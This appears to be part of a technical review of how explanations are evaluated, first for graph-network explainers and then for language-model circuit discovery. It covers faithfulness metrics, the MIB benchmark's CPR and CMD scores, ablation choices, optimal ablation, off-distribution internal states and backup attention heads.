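With DSE or OAR, a low score can come from a bad explanation, from the classifier's behaviour on unfamiliar graphs, or from the autoencoder's errors about which graphs are realistic. The autoencoder may be as hard to inspect as the classifier. A graph that is typical under the autoencoder may also be unusual for the classifier.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge this concern and say SimOAR removes it. SimOAR replaces the second model with a visible rule that limits the number of deletions, and it still beat plain removal and DSE on all four datasets. They therefore recommend SimOAR over OAR.

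The reply answers the charge of opacity, but the rule is still an assumption about what counts as plausible. When Fang and colleagues introduce the autoencoder, they argue that adding or deleting a single edge can take a graph far from the data. SimOAR is safe only if that seldom happens. They support the rule with the observation that graphs with the same number of deletions usually get similar reconstruction losses. But OAR also deletes the same number of edges from every copy of a graph, so if this holds, its weights should be nearly equal and the autoencoder should make little difference. That fits the small gap between OAR and SimOAR on MNIST-sp but doesn't explain the larger gap on MUTAG, 1.00 against 0.80.

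## The same curve for connections inside language models

Researchers who study how language models work draw almost the same curve by removing parts of the model instead of parts of the input text.

A language model predicts the next word of a text. Most current models are transformers, and their layers contain attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLPs, which are small networks that process each position separately. Every component can receive the outputs of all earlier ones, so researchers can draw the model as a graph with components as nodes and the signals between them as edges. A circuit is a small set of these edges that supposedly carries out a task.

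One popular task is indirect object identification (IOI). The text "Anna and Tom sat down to lunch, and Tom passed the salt to" should continue with "Anna". The evaluator pairs it with a counterfactual text, for example one in which Anna passes the salt, so that the right answer becomes "Tom". The procedure is then:

1. Score every edge for its importance across many such pairs.
2. Keep the top share *k* of the edges as the circuit.
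3. Run the model on the original text, but on every other edge substitute the signal from the counterfactual text.
4. Record the logit difference *m*, which is the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom", averaged over the texts.
5. Repeat with other values of *k*.

The height of the curve is the circuit's faithfulness:

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing kept)]

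Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model's logit difference is 4 and that it falls to −4 when the evaluator substitutes every signal. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 has a faithfulness of 4/8, or 0.5. A circuit with a logit difference of 6 has a faithfulness of 10/8, or 1.25, which is above 1 because its logit difference in favor of "Anna" is larger than the full model's.

Faithfulness, *f*, is a rescaled form of Fid−, because 1 − *f* is the drop from keeping only the circuit divided by the drop from keeping nothing. The horizontal axis, *k*, is one minus sparsity. But a circuit is meant to explain a task, so it must use the same edges for every text, whereas a graph explainer ranks the edges of each graph separately.

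### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

To compare ways of scoring edges, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve by two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

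The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, which has school science questions split into an easy and a challenging set. The table gives CMD for some of the scoring methods. The last column gives the mean of the printed values over all 11 combinations of model and task.

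| Scoring method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | ARC challenge, Llama | Mean of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| NAP-IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much the logit difference would change if the evaluator swapped one edge's signal. The two EAP-IG methods average this estimate over several steps between the paired texts. NAP-IG scores whole components, and it does worse partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges. The information flow routes method scores edges by the similarity between signals, without swapping any.

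Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is best on average, though its lead over plain EAP is tiny by CMD. EAP estimates the effect of swapping each edge's signal. Actually making each swap gave a CMD of 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen. They suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

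A circuit that recovers nothing until the whole model is restored scores 0.75, the same as the random ranking. The trapezoid rule gives 0.5 for the axis up to *k* = 0.5 and 0.25 for the rest. The small sizes, which matter most to anyone who wants a compact explanation, contribute little to the score. A method that recovers everything with 0.1 per cent of the edges scores only about 0.01 better than one that needs 2 per cent.

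### Circuits that outdo the model

Three teams entered eight methods in a 2025 competition on the benchmark's circuit track. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues found no clear winner in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Combining several methods' scores worked best on CPR, while a method that filtered out edges whose scores changed sign between samples did especially well on CMD.

In their tables, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for IOI on Gemma-2. These can't come from the same circuits, because a curve with an average height of 3.20 lies at least 2.20 from 1 on average. The CPR circuits were probably chosen by ranking edges by signed score, and the CMD circuits by absolute value. Signed ranking leaves out edges that work against the right answer, which absolute ranking keeps, and leaving them out raises faithfulness far above 1.

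*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding the opposing edges, since including them in a small circuit lowers its faithfulness. The objection is fair, but CPR is worse for anyone who wants an explanation, because it can give a high score to a circuit that does the task three times as decisively as the model, even though such a circuit is a poor account of how the model does the task.

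Results from 2026 show the conflict between CPR and CMD. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its ranking by training, reported first place on the official leaderboard in September with an average score of 5.6, which must be CPR. A month later, in *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) reported that their own method, JuntaLearner, had a better CMD than the released *Matryoshka attribution* circuits on the benchmark's public test set. They also show that, for IOI on GPT-2, the faithfulness of circuits from *Matryoshka attribution* rises well above 1, which CPR rewards and CMD penalises.

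Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a replacement for both areas, the circuit recognition score, which puts circuit size on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count for more. In one of their examples, a curve that rises late and overshoots does better on both CPR and CMD than one that rises early, but worse on the new score. They apply the score to faithfulness and to "kill", the drop in performance after the evaluator replaces the circuit's own signals. Neither CPR nor CMD measures this drop, which is the counterpart of Fid+.

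### Ordinary text, unfamiliar internal states

The text in these tests is never off-distribution, but the signals inside the model can be. An evaluator might set a signal to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on another text. A component may never output zero, and an average of many signals may resemble none of them. Mueller and colleagues prefer signals from a counterfactual text because the component does produce them. But the receiving component then gets a mixture of signals from two texts, which may never occur in normal use.

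Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a simple version of this. Suppose each of a model's internal states consists of two numbers, and the states for one class fill a disc of radius *r*. Measured from the disc's centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural states. Taking the first number from the first state and the second from the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. They show that unless a region is a box aligned with the axes, enough swaps will produce a state outside it.

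They found the same drift in practice with three common ways of editing internal states, but they stress that drift alone doesn't invalidate a result. A change is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. It does harm when it activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

Their example is a network with three hidden units that predicts class A when the units' total is above zero. Natural A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B to a B input turns it into an A, as a researcher would hope. But for one of the two B inputs, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The researcher would conclude that the edit had found the model's route to A. (For the other B input the edit works through unit 1, so there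 the conclusion would be right, although Grant and colleagues describe the whole effect as off-distribution.)

As a partial remedy, they train the edit to keep the altered states close to natural states that have the intended meaning. This reduced the drift in a seven-billion-parameter language model without making the edits less accurate. They acknowledge that reducing drift lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

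### One circuit, many scores

The choice of replacement had already caused trouble before anyone measured this drift. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a circuit for IOI that earlier researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2. The original evaluation had found that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

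- Replacing signals on edges instead of the outputs of whole components raised the score substantially.
- Using signals from another text instead of averages lowered it, though for edges the difference could have been chance.
- Replacing signals at every word position, instead of respecting the positions named in the circuit, also lowered it.

Some combinations gave scores below zero. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, with edges and specific word positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent. Scores for individual texts varied even more, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can average near 100 per cent but seldom match the model.

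Some of this variation is legitimate. For example, a tiny transformer with a known program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. The model uses the information carried by one edge only for the position of each character, and positions are the same in every text. Substituting the signal from another text therefore changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the program. The edge belongs to the correct circuit if signals are replaced with zeros, but not if they are replaced with signals from another text. Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement partly defines the task. For IOI, zeros would bring in the components that make the model output a name at all, while averages would test only the choice between names.

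### Optimal ablation

The two-cause problem also arises when a component inside the model is replaced. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separated two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of information the component supplied. Spoofing is the harm from what the replacement puts in, either because the model now processes the text as if it were a different one or because conflicting signals produce a state that never occurred in training.

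Their remedy is to replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the constant *a* that minimises the average gap between the altered model's output and the full model's output

A constant carries no information about which text the model is reading, so the deletion is complete. The best constant also does the least damage on average of any replacement chosen independently of the text, because a random replacement only picks among constants. Any extra damage from zeros, averages or random signals must therefore be spoofing.

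For the median component in GPT-2 on IOI, the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeros, 33.0 per cent as much as averages and 17.7 per cent as much as random signals. Most of the damage from these usual replacements was due to spoofing. With circuits of 1,000 edges, the best constants gave a gap 32 per cent smaller than counterfactual signals did and 88 per cent smaller than random signals did.

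Li and Janson say that some spoofing can remain because every constant may convey something. The opposite error is also possible, because gradient descent fits the constants to make the circuit match the full model and might find values that make up for missing parts in a way the model never uses. The best constants also change with the circuit, so finding them takes too much compute for search methods that try edges one by one. Mueller and colleagues later tried a simplified version for scoring edges and found it about as good as averages and worse than counterfactual signals, but their evaluation also used counterfactual signals, which favoured scores computed the same way.

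### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) whether these problems lead researchers to pick the wrong circuit. They took pairs of equal-size circuits from the same search method and scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then ran each circuit on fresh texts and checked how often it gave the full model's answer or, for one task, a correct one.

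When the replacement signals came from other texts, the circuit that did worse on the fresh texts had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method. These figures come from four tasks in ordinary pretrained models. Choosing circuits by this score lost one or two percentage points on average, so many of the pairs were close to ties.

Scoring with zeros led to far worse choices in a separate test with edited versions of known circuits. On a task about completing years, choosing by faithfulness gave the wrong circuit in 53.4 per cent of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But Geng and colleagues always ran the fresh-text check with signals from other texts, so some of this disagreement may arise only because zeros and swapped signals measure different things, as Miller and colleagues had argued.

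Geng and colleagues blame "context distortion", in which the kept components have to work with altered inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had consistently ranked wrongly and restored the model's own signals on some of the edges outside the circuits. This reversed 96 of the rankings, and the reversals held on fresh texts. That count is generous, because they tried up to 50 random selections of edges per pair, and some selections restored most of the missing signals. The stronger evidence is that restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of incoming edges was enough in 60 of the pairs, which means that which circuit looked better depended on a few altered signals.

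### Backups that switch on

Ranking, explanation size, the choice of replacement and the two possible causes of a drop all carry over from inputs to circuits. The explainers can carry over too. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adapts PGExplainer, which was built for graph networks, to find circuits in models where the correct edges are known.

A bond from one molecule can't be put into the same place in another, but a language model produces a signal on every edge for every text, so a second text can always supply a natural replacement. The difficulty is finding a suitable second text. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, identifies building good pairs of texts as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit research to a few standard tasks.

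A redundant part of a language model can change its behavior when an evaluator removes the part it duplicates, whereas the second NO2 group in p-dinitrobenzene stays the same when the first is removed. GPT-2 has attention heads that copy the right name to the output in IOI, and backup heads that take over when an evaluator disables the main ones. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of each set of heads by replacing its signals, the backups scored 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14, because the backups had compensated for the main heads.

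They then held randomly chosen later components at their normal values during each test, so they could not compensate. The main heads now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which fits what the heads do in normal use. But this correction also combines signals that would not normally occur together, since the later components keep their normal values while the earlier ones are changed.
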